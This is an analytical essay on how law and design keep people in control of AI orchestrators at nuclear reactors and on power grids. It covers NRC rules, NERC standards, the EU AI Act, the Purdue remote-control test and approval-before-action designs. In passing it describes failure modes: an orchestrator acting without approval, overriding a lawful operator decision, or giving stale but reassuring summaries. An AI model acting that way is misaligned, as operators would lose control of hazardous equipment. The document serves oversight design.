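Suppose a small reactor supplies a data centre, and the data centre's energy-management software requests an increase from 60 to 80 megawatts within ten minutes. One of the plant's feedwater pumps is out for repair, so the plant can safely produce only 70. Any one of three responses would satisfy the rule. An operator could turn the request down. A control system that accounts for the pump outage could raise the output to 70 and hold it there. A protection system could let the power climb until it crossed a conservative limit and then intervene, which is a cruder way to limit output.

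The word "immediately" matters if a human is responsible for refusing, because an operator who has left the desk, or who supervises remotely over a link that has just failed, cannot refuse immediately. A plant where this could happen would also need a way to refuse automatically.

Paragraph (f) also lifts the monitoring requirement during load following. If a plant relies on an automated controller, section 53.740 therefore allows an outside signal to change the plant's power without an operator consenting to the change or watching it. The ban on unlicensed manipulation of the controls still applies, but load following would make little sense if the ban covered rods that a control system moves automatically. This supports the reading that automatic movement does not count as manipulation, at least where the NRC has approved the automation.

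So the law does not always require a human to hold the veto at new American plants. There is a good case for the NRC's choice. Demand can change every few minutes, day and night, and a person asked to consent each time would soon do so without thought. An automated controller applies the same checks to every request, and it does not have to use AI. The University of Michigan's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) describes an algorithm based on reactor physics that adjusted a microreactor's power with an error of 0.234% while staying within safety constraints. That result comes from detailed simulations, so it is little evidence of how the controller would handle failed sensors or worn pumps in a real plant.

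A controller, though, can refuse only for reasons its designers thought of. If the request for more power came while the crew was testing a backup generator, an experienced supervisor would postpone the increase even with every measurement within its limits. A plant that relied on the controller alone would raise the power during the test.

The power to refuse an unsafe demand is also narrower than supervisory primacy. Paragraph (f) does not let a controller overrule an operator who wants the power held steady, but it does not guarantee the operator a means of holding it steady, because it requires only one person or system capable of refusing unsafe demands. An owner who wanted both load following and supervisory primacy could let the controller handle small changes within a range set by the supervisor, require approval for larger ones, and give the supervisor a way to stop following demand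 at any time. Supervisory primacy is stricter than the law here, so owners would have to adopt it by choice.

Paragraph (f) does not require the automated control system that refuses demands to be separate from the software that makes them. If one orchestrator both sells the plant's electricity and decides whether the plant can safely deliver it, a single error, such as a wrong estimate of the feedwater pump's condition, could cause it to make a bad demand and also let it through. Other parts of the regulations govern the design of protection equipment, but an owner should not rely on an orchestrator alone to check its own demands.

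### Breaking the rules in an emergency

Part 53 does require a human decision in one situation. A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications that set the plant's operating limits. Under section 53.740(h), the owner may take reasonable action that departs from them in an emergency if public health and safety need it immediately and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. At a minimum, a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator must approve the departure beforehand. At a permanently closed plant, a certified fuel handler may approve it. Part 50 has a similar provision for existing plants.

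The contrast with load following makes sense. Designers can work out beforehand when a plant should refuse more power, because the relevant limits are known, but they cannot list the emergencies in which following the rules would be dangerous. Someone on the spot has to judge whether departing from the rules is reasonable and whether a lawful alternative exists, and the NRC wants that person to be qualified.

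An orchestrator could therefore find and propose a departure from the technical specifications, perhaps faster than the crew would, but it could not lawfully make the decision. The rule also means that the crew needs a way to control the plant without going through the orchestrator. A cautious engineer might program the specifications into the orchestrator as limits it can never cross. If every command to the plant passed through it, the orchestrator would then block an operator who had lawfully decided to cross one of those limits.

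### How Britain divides the responsibility

British law has a similar requirement, but it makes the site's licensee responsible for choosing qualified people. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. Condition 26 allows operations that may affect safety only under the control and supervision of suitably qualified and experienced people appointed for that purpose by the licensee. Condition 12 requires the licensee to make arrangements for choosing such people, including the "duly authorised persons" who control and supervise the most important work. The regulator does not license each reactor operator, whereas the NRC does at existing American plants.

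The British condition is broader in one respect, because it applies to any operation that may affect safety, even if it doesn't change the reactor's power. It would cover an orchestrator that shut down a cooling system for spent fuel, although spent fuel in a pool has no power level to control. The licensee has to show that a qualified person controlled and supervised the operation, so no one has to decide whether software can "manipulate" something.

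How closely that person must supervise is less clear. "Control and supervision" could mean approving each step or watching a screen, ready to stop the system, and the licensee would have to justify its choice to the regulator. The American requirement of consent is more definite on this point. Condition 24 may be a bigger obstacle for orchestrators, because it requires operations that may affect safety to follow written operating instructions. An orchestrator can easily meet this condition if it selects an approved procedure and helps the crew through it. If it composes a new sequence for each request, someone with authority must review the sequence and adopt it as an instruction before anyone uses it.

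### The Purdue test

The remote power-control test that Patel reported as an American first shows how a reactor's operators can let outside software affect its power while giving up very little control. The reactor, PUR-1, is an underground research and teaching reactor on Purdue's campus in Indiana. Its licensed power is 10 kilowatts, according to *Digital Control System Purdue University*, a brochure from Curtiss-Wright, which supplied its controls. A large power reactor produces roughly 300,000 times as much heat. PUR-1 suits such a test because it is the only reactor the NRC has licensed with entirely digital instruments and controls.

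Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a control system that linked the laboratory's supercomputers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana, and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. To smooth out small fluctuations and keep the power steady, the software calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions across the country. The first stage used an ordinary digital control loop. In the second, the team added a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results.

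So AI was involved, but only in the second stage. The laboratory mentions no language model or planner, so the system was not an orchestrator. It was closer to the machine-learning controller that Bye would limit to a few inputs and outputs, and the Purdue engineers limited theirs tightly.

Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe the arrangement at Purdue in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*. A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine that is kept up to date with the machine's measurements. Readings leave PUR-1's control system through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, so the twin cannot send commands back to that system. It sends them instead to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which has its own controller and rod. The rod is made of indium foils sealed in plastic and sits on an aluminium arm moved by a motorised actuator.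 It can change the reactivity only slightly.

This is probably the auxiliary rod in the Idaho test. If so, the software never had access to the reactor's three ordinary control rods. The laboratory's statement that the test involved no manual control-rod manipulation on site would then mean that nobody at Purdue had to move a rod to keep the power steady, not that AI had taken over the operators' controls.

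Theos and colleagues built several methods for moving the rod. One of them, the twin's predictive controller, works under further limits on power, added reactivity and how fast the power may change. The team also wanted the whole cycle of measuring, calculating and responding to take less than a second. In separate tests, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 reactor signals took about 390 milliseconds on average. When data packets went missing, a mathematical model of the reactor could estimate its state until the readings returned. Delays and missing data matter for remote control because a controller that acts on old readings can push the power the wrong way.

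Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division, said the reactor's own safety controls could overrule the software and "always have the final say in this experiment". PUR-1 trips, or shuts down, automatically when certain measurements go out of bounds. But this protection comes from another machine, and the announcement does not identify a person who could halt the remote loop or explain how that person would have done it. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) repeats Ritter's remark and adds nothing on this point.

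Part 50 requires a licensed operator at PUR-1's controls whenever the reactor is running. That operator could have countered the auxiliary rod with the ordinary ones. When Theos and colleagues measured the auxiliary rod's effect, they moved it in small increments while an operator used the ordinary rods to keep the chain reaction steady.

The legal status of the auxiliary rod is less clear. The laboratory says the system meets the NRC's requirements by operating alongside the safety controls and not in place of them. That addresses protection but not who may move the rod. On a literal reading, the rod is a control because moving it directly affects reactivity, which raises the question about manipulation again. If it counts as experimental equipment outside the reactor's controls, paragraph (j) applies, and the operator on duty had to know of its movements and consent to them. The operator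 would most naturally consent to the whole experiment, since nobody could approve adjustments made every second.

The test showed only that remote software, including a trained model, could hold a very small reactor steady by moving one weak rod. The software did not start the reactor, follow a changing demand or deal with a fault. A power plant could not simply copy this arrangement, because a rod weak enough to be harmless is too weak to run the plant. Builders of software for operating power reactors would therefore need another way to keep it safe.

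### Less than five percent human intervention

Some American officials hope to go much further. In December 2025, Rian Bahran, the Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, spoke at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium on AI in Vienna. One of his slides estimated that plants using AI would need less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

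Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the claims on the slides "quite concerning". Khlaaf saw the five percent figure and the plans to have AI write safety analyses and licensing documents as evidence of "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". Khlaaf considers this unheard of in other safety-critical fields, where rules for AI usually stress meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident, and that people could lose the know-how to step in.

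404 Media's article includes no reply from the department. Bahran spoke of keeping "humans in the loop", but in reference to AI tools for designing reactors. For operations, Bahran described software that would interpret plant data, spot early deviations and recommend preventive action, which sounds more like advice than control. In July 2026 the Idaho laboratory, which the department owns, described the department's Genesis Mission as using AI to speed up nuclear work, including operation, "with human-in-the-loop workflows". This general description did not address Khlaaf's criticism or withdraw the estimate.

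The dispute is hard to settle because it is unclear what the five percent measures. If it means control actions, it would be unremarkable, since automatic controllers already adjust valves and pumps all day and people probably make far fewer than one in twenty of the adjustments at an ordinary plant. Cutting crews' decisions or working hours to five percent of what they are now would be drastic. Khlaaf's fear that the department means to eliminate human intervention goes further than the slide does, but such a vague figure gives the public little reason to dismiss that fear.

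The number of interventions also doesn't show who is in charge. A supervisor might step in twice a month whether the software needs approval for every consequential action or rarely requests it. Under Part 50, both plants would need the same crew on shift, including an operator at the controls who might take no action all night. Under Part 53, a developer with a self-reliant design could ask the NRC to approve a much smaller staff. Reviewers would then have to decide what those few people must still be able to see, refuse and stop, and they couldn't determine that from an estimate of how often the staff are likely to intervene.

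## Who may direct the power grid, and what AI law adds

In North America, companies must follow the orders they receive from a grid control room, and the people who give those orders must be certified. These rules, like those for reactors, predate AI orchestrators. The European Union has passed a law about AI itself, which covers some systems used to supply electricity. Neither the grid rules nor the EU law requires a person to approve each consequential action in advance.

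### The chain of command

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. According to *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards*, from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), these standards become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them, and either NERC or FERC can then enforce them. Canadian regulators adopt the standards separately.

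Three kinds of organisation can give orders under these standards. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations in its area, a balancing authority keeps generation matched to demand, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region that contains several transmission operators and balancing authorities. One company may hold more than one of these roles.

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions. Suppose a line is overloading and the operator tells a nearby power station to cut its output by 100 megawatts. The station must comply unless that is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. It can't refuse on the grounds that it would lose money or that its staff think the order is a mistake. If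 it can't comply, it must inform the operator, and auditors may later ask for a copy of the requirement it relied on.

Balancing authorities have the same power, and TOP-001-6 requires them and transmission operators to obey each other, so each could be bound by the other's contrary order. A reliability coordinator can resolve such a conflict, because NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017), or IRO-001-4, requires both to follow the coordinator's instructions, with the same exceptions. When figures differ for how much a line can safely carry, TOP-001-6 requires the transmission operator to use the most restrictive one.

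Grid standards therefore already provide some of the ranking that an orchestrator needs when two authorised people disagree. But they rank organisations, so a utility still has to decide which of two people in its own control room prevails.

FERC insisted that these duties apply in ordinary conditions as well as in emergencies, because a decision to switch a line, or to leave it as it is, can matter in both. If the control room orders a power station to hold its output down, an orchestrator that plans for the highest revenue must keep to the order in every new plan until the control room lifts it. If the orchestrator rejects a lawful order because a programmer gave it a stricter limit than the equipment needs, the station's operating company could be in breach, since the company has the duty to comply whatever software it uses.

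### Certified people and uncertified software

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, or PER-003-2, requires the three kinds of organisation to fill their real-time operating positions with system operators who hold a NERC certificate. A reliability coordinator's operators must show competence in eight areas, including voltage, emergency operations and the balance of supply and demand. People without a certificate, such as trainees, may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the work. NERC treats any failure to staff a position with a certified operator as a severe violation.

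None of these three standards mentions AI. Whether software could issue a binding order depends mostly on how NERC defines an Operating Instruction, which is a command by "operating personnel" responsible for running the grid in real time. The definition excludes discussion of options. NERC's *Project 2007-02, COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*, the drafting team's explanation of the wording, adds that the definition is not meant to cover electronic instructions from one system to another. The explanation is not binding, but it agrees with the plain meaning of "personnel".

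An orchestrator's recommendation that a power station reduce its output is only an option and binds nobody. If a certified operator accepts the recommendation and phones the station to order the reduction, the operator has issued an Operating Instruction, which the station must obey. If the orchestrator contacts the station on its own initiative, the station has no duty under TOP-001-6 to comply.

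However, the station's staff might not realise this if the orchestrator used a synthetic voice. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2017) requires the person who receives a spoken instruction to repeat it, and the person who gave it to confirm or correct the repetition. There is good reason for this, since a study of nearly 400 switching mishaps, which the drafting team cites, attributed about 19% of the errors to failures of communication. Repeating an instruction shows only that the words arrived correctly, so a utility that lets software make calls would need another way to prove that a certified person decided on the instruction.

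The rules leave a larger gap for electronic commands. Control rooms already send automatic signals that adjust generators every few seconds, without anyone issuing an Operating Instruction. An orchestrator connected to the same channel could also operate equipment, even though it has no authority to give orders. If a transmission operator's orchestrator opened one of the company's breakers, the company could call this one of its "own actions", because TOP-001-6 does not specify who or what within the company must act.

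PER-003-2 would still require a certified operator at the desk. That person would be responsible for the orchestrator's actions but might not have approved them. The grid standards are weaker here than Part 50's rule for reactor equipment outside the main controls, which requires a licensed operator's consent before anyone uses that equipment. A utility could close the gap by treating the orchestrator like an uncertified trainee, whose work a certified operator directly supervises, but it would still have to decide whether direct supervision means approving each step or only watching.

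NERC's cybersecurity standards do not fill the gap either. They cover systems that monitor or control the high-voltage grid. According to an opinion post on the industry site Energy Central, they contain no provisions for or against AI because nearly all of them date from before generative AI became important. An AI tool on such a system would still have to meet the rules for any other software there. In March 2026 Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, held a talk on examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks, but the talk created no new duties.

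### What control-room assistants leave to people

Grid operators have mostly started with tools that inform or advise. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, describes decision-support systems that give operators insights and recommendations in real time. A system that recommends one action is at level 4 on the ten-level scale, and the operator still has to carry out the action. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents the benefit as faster and better-informed decisions "during critical moments". Operators also have the least time to question a recommendation in those moments.

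*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot with a narrower purpose at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid. The pilot uses a large language model supplied by Open Access Technology International (OATI) to help manage and coordinate planned maintenance. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives the example of an operator who asks which outages affect "COI". A general chatbot might take this to mean a certificate of insurance, but a tool built for the industry should recognise the California–Oregon Intertie, a major link between the two states' grids, and list the relevant outages.

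OATI, the supplier, describes its own approach as human-in-the-loop by design, with answers that people can trace. Human control also depends on the tool's list of outages being complete. If the tool omits a line that is already down for repairs, an operator might approve work on a second line that the grid cannot spare. The operator would be deciding on incomplete information, with no obvious reason to doubt it.

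Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents eGridGPT, a generative AI system for the grid, and its alarm dashboard, SEA-IT. The dashboard comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory in Colorado, and the model behind it runs on the site's own computers. Choi lists five roles for AI in a control room: producing accurate results by learning physical laws, assisting operators with real-time guidance, automating repetitive tasks, adding context to raw data, and keeping work in line with the organisation's goals. The list does not include making the final decision, but "automating repetitive tasks" is vague, because it could cover both drafting a shift report and switching a voltage-control device.

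*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter a transmission operator's control room. When a line is congested, engineers usually look for remedies by hand, drawing on experience and running simulations. GridOptions searches for several good, distinct remedies and gives the operator evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

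For example, one remedy might relieve the line completely but need five switching actions, while another needs only one but leaves less spare capacity. A program that ranked remedies by a single score would hide that choice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues chose this design because they expect it to make better use of operators' expertise and to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool, but they report no measurements of how operators behave with it. The drone experiment is a reason for caution, since its participants hardly ever rejected all the options offered.

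### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy had the authority to prevent it but did not know they needed to act. A joint American and Canadian task force later reconstructed the events of that afternoon.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators saw no sign of this on their screens and took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff found that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, each time pushing more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring organisations reported signs of trouble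 by phone, but the operators discounted the early calls because they did not match what their own systems showed.

The regional reliability coordinator also had an incomplete view of the grid. It relied on a state estimator, a program that estimates the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. An analyst had corrected a problem with the program around midday but forgot to set it to run automatically again. Just after 4:05 p.m. another important line in Ohio disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

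The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have stopped the blackout from spreading. FirstEnergy's operators were allowed to do this, and no machine would have overruled them. In terms of the five conditions, their orders would have prevailed, but they lacked the information to see that they needed to give any.

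Approval before action would not have helped, because the harm came from a failure to act. An approval gate can block a bad proposal, but it does nothing when the orchestrator fails to detect a problem and proposes no action. Sharma and Pursiainen count such errors of omission, along with wrong actions, among the central weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure. A supervisor therefore needs a source of information independent of the orchestrator, and the freedom to act when the orchestrator has proposed nothing.

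NERC's standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout. Several of today's binding requirements address the kinds of failure that FirstEnergy and its reliability coordinator had that day. Under TOP-001-6, a transmission operator must ensure that someone or something assesses the state of its grid at least once every 30 minutes. The operator must also notify its reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of planned outages of its monitoring and control equipment, and of unplanned outages that last 30 minutes or more. Its system operators must have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of that equipment.

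That last requirement could apply to an AI orchestrator that assesses the grid in real time, which is plausibly one of the "monitoring and assessment capabilities" that the standard covers. If so, system operators would have the authority to refuse when the utility's IT department wants to take the orchestrator offline for an update. It is less clear whether the requirement covers an update that changes how the model behaves without interrupting it, although such an update might mislead operators more than an hour offline would.

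These duties also depend on somebody noticing that a tool has failed. FERC quotes a task force recommendation that NERC require training for operators, computer staff and their supervisors to recognise and respond to "abnormal automation system activity". AI makes such activity harder to recognise. FirstEnergy's alarm system went silent when it failed, but a language model that summarises alarms could lose its live data and keep producing plausible, reassuring summaries of an old situation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a proposal by Antoine Marot and colleagues for an AI agent that warns grid operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. This would help in some cases, but the agent could not warn operators of a fault that left its confidence wrongly high.

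### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use, whether or not the person operating the grid is certified. It sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk, which include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

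For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is working abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
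- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act also requires the organisation using the system, which it calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider's built-in measures should include, where appropriate, limits that the system itself cannot override. These limits resemble Flores Montano's built-in constraints, though the Act does not require that changing them involve rebuilding the system.

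The last item on the list is stricter than the condition that a supervisor can stop the orchestrator, because it requires the system to halt in a safe state. In the earlier hospital example, the developer would have to work out what the system should do if someone stops it between disconnecting one line and connecting the next. It might finish the transfer, return to the old line, or pause only at steps where pausing is harmless.

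These duties are binding, and breaching them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. They do not apply yet. For uses on the high-risk list, including electricity supply, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI that forms part of products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

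The Act as adopted also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installed an orchestrator in 2027 might therefore avoid the requirements at first, but probably not for long, because replacing the orchestrator's central language model looks like a significant change.

### Oversight that is possible and approval that is required

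Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not generally require a person to agree before the system acts. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

If an orchestrator opens two breakers and closes another to reroute power because a line is overheating, while a trained supervisor watches a clear display with a working stop control within reach, it could well satisfy Article 14. The law requires a way to stop the system, which Baum and Laux call a "switch". But supervisory primacy requires a "gate", meaning approval before a consequential action. If the owner had classed this switching as consequential, the orchestrator would fail that condition because nobody authorised it beforehand.

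Lawmakers seem to have made this choice deliberately, since another paragraph of Article 14 does require human confirmation before action, for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, a deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers did not extend this requirement to electricity.

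Article 14 can arguably be read more strictly. It requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Intervening afterwards achieves very little when an action is irreversible, such as energising a line while a crew is working on it. A regulator could reasonably conclude that oversight of such actions is effective only if a person approves them in advance. The same reasoning would favour monitoring for routine voltage adjustments. This reading makes sense of the word "effectively", but someone must still decide which actions need advance approval and which need only monitoring.

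The developer will usually be the first to judge how much human control an orchestrator needs, even though it may want to sell a fast, independent one. For high-risk uses in electricity supply, the Act lets providers carry out their own conformity assessment without an outside body checking it beforehand, though authorities can investigate and penalise them later. A utility that wants approval gates should specify them in its purchase contract, because a declaration of conformity may not include them.

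Technical standards offer more detail. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can. ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses using conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### Would the Act cover a reactor's orchestrator?

The electricity entry does not mention nuclear power. In ordinary usage, a nuclear plant helps to supply electricity, and the Act's stated reason for the entry, that failures could endanger lives on a large scale, applies at least as strongly to a reactor as to a substation. But nuclear safety in the EU also has its own treaty, Euratom, and other EU laws sometimes separate a plant's electrical equipment from its nuclear equipment. The introductory text of the 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities,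 from which the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure, says that electricity generation may include the parts of a nuclear plant that transmit electricity, but not the specifically nuclear parts.

If the same division applies to the AI Act's list, an orchestrator that manages the plant's switchyard could be high-risk, while one that moves control rods would fall outside the entry. That would be odd for a law concerned with danger. The list contains no such exclusion, so a court might well reject the division.

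A reactor's orchestrator would also have to be a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. Read literally, this would exclude an orchestrator that the plant needs to run. The binding definition is broader because it includes components whose malfunction endangers people. An orchestrator that could shut off a reactor's cooling pumps easily fits that definition, and the binding text should outweigh the introduction.

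So an orchestrator that controls equipment important to safety probably falls under the entry, though a developer has reason to argue otherwise until a court or regulator decides. A document-search tool such as NIVA probably does not, at least while it informs maintenance work and its mistakes cannot directly endanger anyone. Even if the AI Act did not cover a reactor's orchestrator, the orchestrator would still need the national nuclear regulator's acceptance.

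### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) places the guidance in the context of the power industry's growing use of AI to find equipment faults, improve predictive maintenance and help operators make faster decisions. Under the guidance's four principles, organisations should understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular use, establish governance for it, and build safety and security into the systems that use it.

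The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and recommend keeping a human in the loop for important decisions. They think large language models in particular should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. This guidance is closer to supervisory primacy than Article 14 is. It would allow a language model to explain an alarm or draft a switching plan, but not to decide on its own that a line is safe for a crew to touch.

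The agencies advise operators to plan for the AI to fail, so that the physical process can continue or stop safely without it. People need to be able to bypass the system and work manually or with conventional automation. A utility should test this by switching the AI off during an exercise, because staff may have come to depend on it in ways nobody wrote down.

CISA cannot fine a utility for ignoring the guidance, but binding rules on the American grid make some of it hard to ignore. TOP-001-6 requires a transmission operator to make an assessment at least every 30 minutes, with no exception for a broken AI tool. If the operator relies on an orchestrator for this and the orchestrator fails just after completing an assessment, the control room has half an hour to produce the next one some other way. It therefore needs a conventional program ready and someone on shift who knows how to use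 it.

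## Approval before action, and the time it needs

The law seldom requires approval before action, so an owner who wants that protection has to design it. The approval step is easy to build, but it is hard to ensure that a qualified person can judge each proposal while there is still time to act. On a power grid, that time can be very short.

### From proposal to confirmation

Suppose the orchestrator is ready to take the transmission line out of service on Thursday morning. Under approval before action, its request to open the first circuit breaker passes through six steps:

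1. Proposal: the orchestrator specifies which breaker it wants to open, when, and what it expects to happen to the flows on nearby lines.
2. Check against limits: conventional software, separate from the language model, calculates those flows and rejects the proposal if a line would overheat.
3. Display: the supervisor sees the reasons, the alternatives, and the latest time at which a decision would still be useful.
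4. Authorisation: the supervisor approves, edits or rejects the proposal.
5. Dispatch: the control software confirms that the command matches the approval, repeats the limit check on fresh measurements, and sends the command.
6. Confirmation: sensors on the breaker, and not the orchestrator's own account, show whether it opened.

The option to edit comes from a framework by LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents. Bengio and colleagues describe how it lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each call to a tool. In a control room, a supervisor who changes the time or breaker creates an action that nobody has tested, so the edited version should go back to the limit check.

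Flores Montano proposes a validator that checks actions before they are carried out and can allow an action, hold it with a plain-language explanation, or recommend a safer one. The preprint does not make clear whether "allow" records a human decision or only the validator's own verdict. Under supervisory primacy, "allow" can mean only that the proposal may go to the supervisor. Otherwise the validator would be approving actions itself, and the supervisor would see only the ones it held.

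Approvals can also become outdated. A supervisor may approve opening a breaker based on the current state of the grid, and a generator may fail a minute later. The second limit check catches changes that make the action unsafe, but an action can stay within its limits and no longer make sense. Approvals should therefore expire, and expire sooner when conditions are changing fast.

### Acting first and allowing override

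If the orchestrator acts first, as Flores Montano points out, the supervisor's override has to win a race against the action. A high-voltage breaker opens in about a tenth of a second or less. The supervisor has to notice the command, work out what it will do and reach for the control, which takes seconds at best. An override prevents harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to work < time until the harm

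When the orchestrator opens a breaker, the supervisor cannot intervene in time. They can close it again, but that is a new switching action with its own risks, and it does not undo the outage at a factory that lost power in between. If the orchestrator instead starts lowering a power station's output over 40 minutes, a supervisor who notices after five minutes can halt the change when it is one-eighth complete, so an override may be protection enough.

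Approval before action removes the race because nothing moves until the supervisor decides. But it introduces a deadline, which the supervisor meets only if:

time in the queue + time to review + time for the action to work < time until it is too late

A late approval can do as much damage as a late override, so neither design is safer in every case. Overrides suit slow actions that operators can reverse. Approval suits actions that are safe to postpone but can do harm quickly once they begin, such as connecting a repaired power line that a crew may still be touching.

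### Whether one approval covers the next step

Flores Montano's design also forbids automatic chaining. After the first breaker opens, the orchestrator may not treat that as permission to open the next. It reports the result and waits, and the supervisor must decide again before any further consequential action.

The rule makes sense because each step produces information. In the switching sequence, a test that the line is dead comes before the step that earths it. If the test finds voltage, perhaps because the breaker at the far end has failed to open, earthing the line would cause a short circuit. A supervisor who approved the whole sequence at eight o'clock assumed that the test would pass.

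But requiring approval for every switch movement would be tedious and sometimes dangerous. A supervisor who has just read a twenty-step plan learns little from the fifth request to approve it. Some steps also leave equipment in a state in which it should not be left while waiting for approval. In the earlier example of the hospital's power supply, pausing for approval halfway through the transfer would do the same harm as the badly timed stop.

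A better definition of one action is a set of fixed steps that begins and ends where the equipment can safely wait. The hospital transfer would then need one approval, and the line outage might need two, with a compulsory stop at the voltage test. Any unexpected result would cancel the rest of the approval, and the control software would bring the equipment to the nearest safe state. Flores Montano sets no limit on the size of an action, so an owner could evade the rule by calling a whole morning's switching one action.

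### Which actions need approval

The owner also has to decide which actions count as consequential. Nuclear regulators have published a rough starting point. In CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators place AI systems on two scales, which are the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy. The document imposes no requirements, and the regulators add that it is not formal guidance either. It divides systems into four regions:

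| | AI informs or advises people | AI makes decisions, with or without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3, such as help with maintaining safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

Regions 3 and 4 differ mostly in whether people have time to verify the AI's output. In region 3, people can verify it before anyone acts on it, and the regulators want a robust process for doing so because an unnoticed error could be serious. In region 4, people may be able to verify the output in principle, but not "within a reasonable time limit", so either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must deal with its failures.

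A system's place in this scheme can therefore depend on how busy its supervisor is. An orchestrator that proposes changes to a plant's cooling belongs in region 3 if the supervisor has ten minutes to examine each proposal. If proposals arrive faster than the supervisor can read them, the orchestrator moves into region 4, even though nobody has changed the software.

The scale of autonomy comes from the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which has five "notional" levels. They are coarser than the ten-level scale from human-factors research:

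| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1, insight | Assists people with matters that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect them, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3, operation | Decides and acts under human oversight |
| 4, fully autonomous | Operates without relying on human intervention or oversight |

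An orchestrator with an approval gate falls between levels 2 and 3, because a person makes the decision but software carries it out. The level matters because the NRC expects that higher levels may need more scrutiny. An operator who presses "approve" instead of carrying out the recommendation by hand also loses a last chance to notice that the label on the switch does not match the plan.

Both schemes classify whole systems, whereas an approval gate has to classify actions. The same orchestrator might search old maintenance records, which needs no approval, and then submit a request to open a valve. Bengio and colleagues report a more useful test from Singapore's government, with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. Energising a line that a crew has been repairing meets at least the first two. A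 small voltage adjustment would normally meet none of them, but fifteen requests in an hour might count as unusual if the orchestrator usually makes two.

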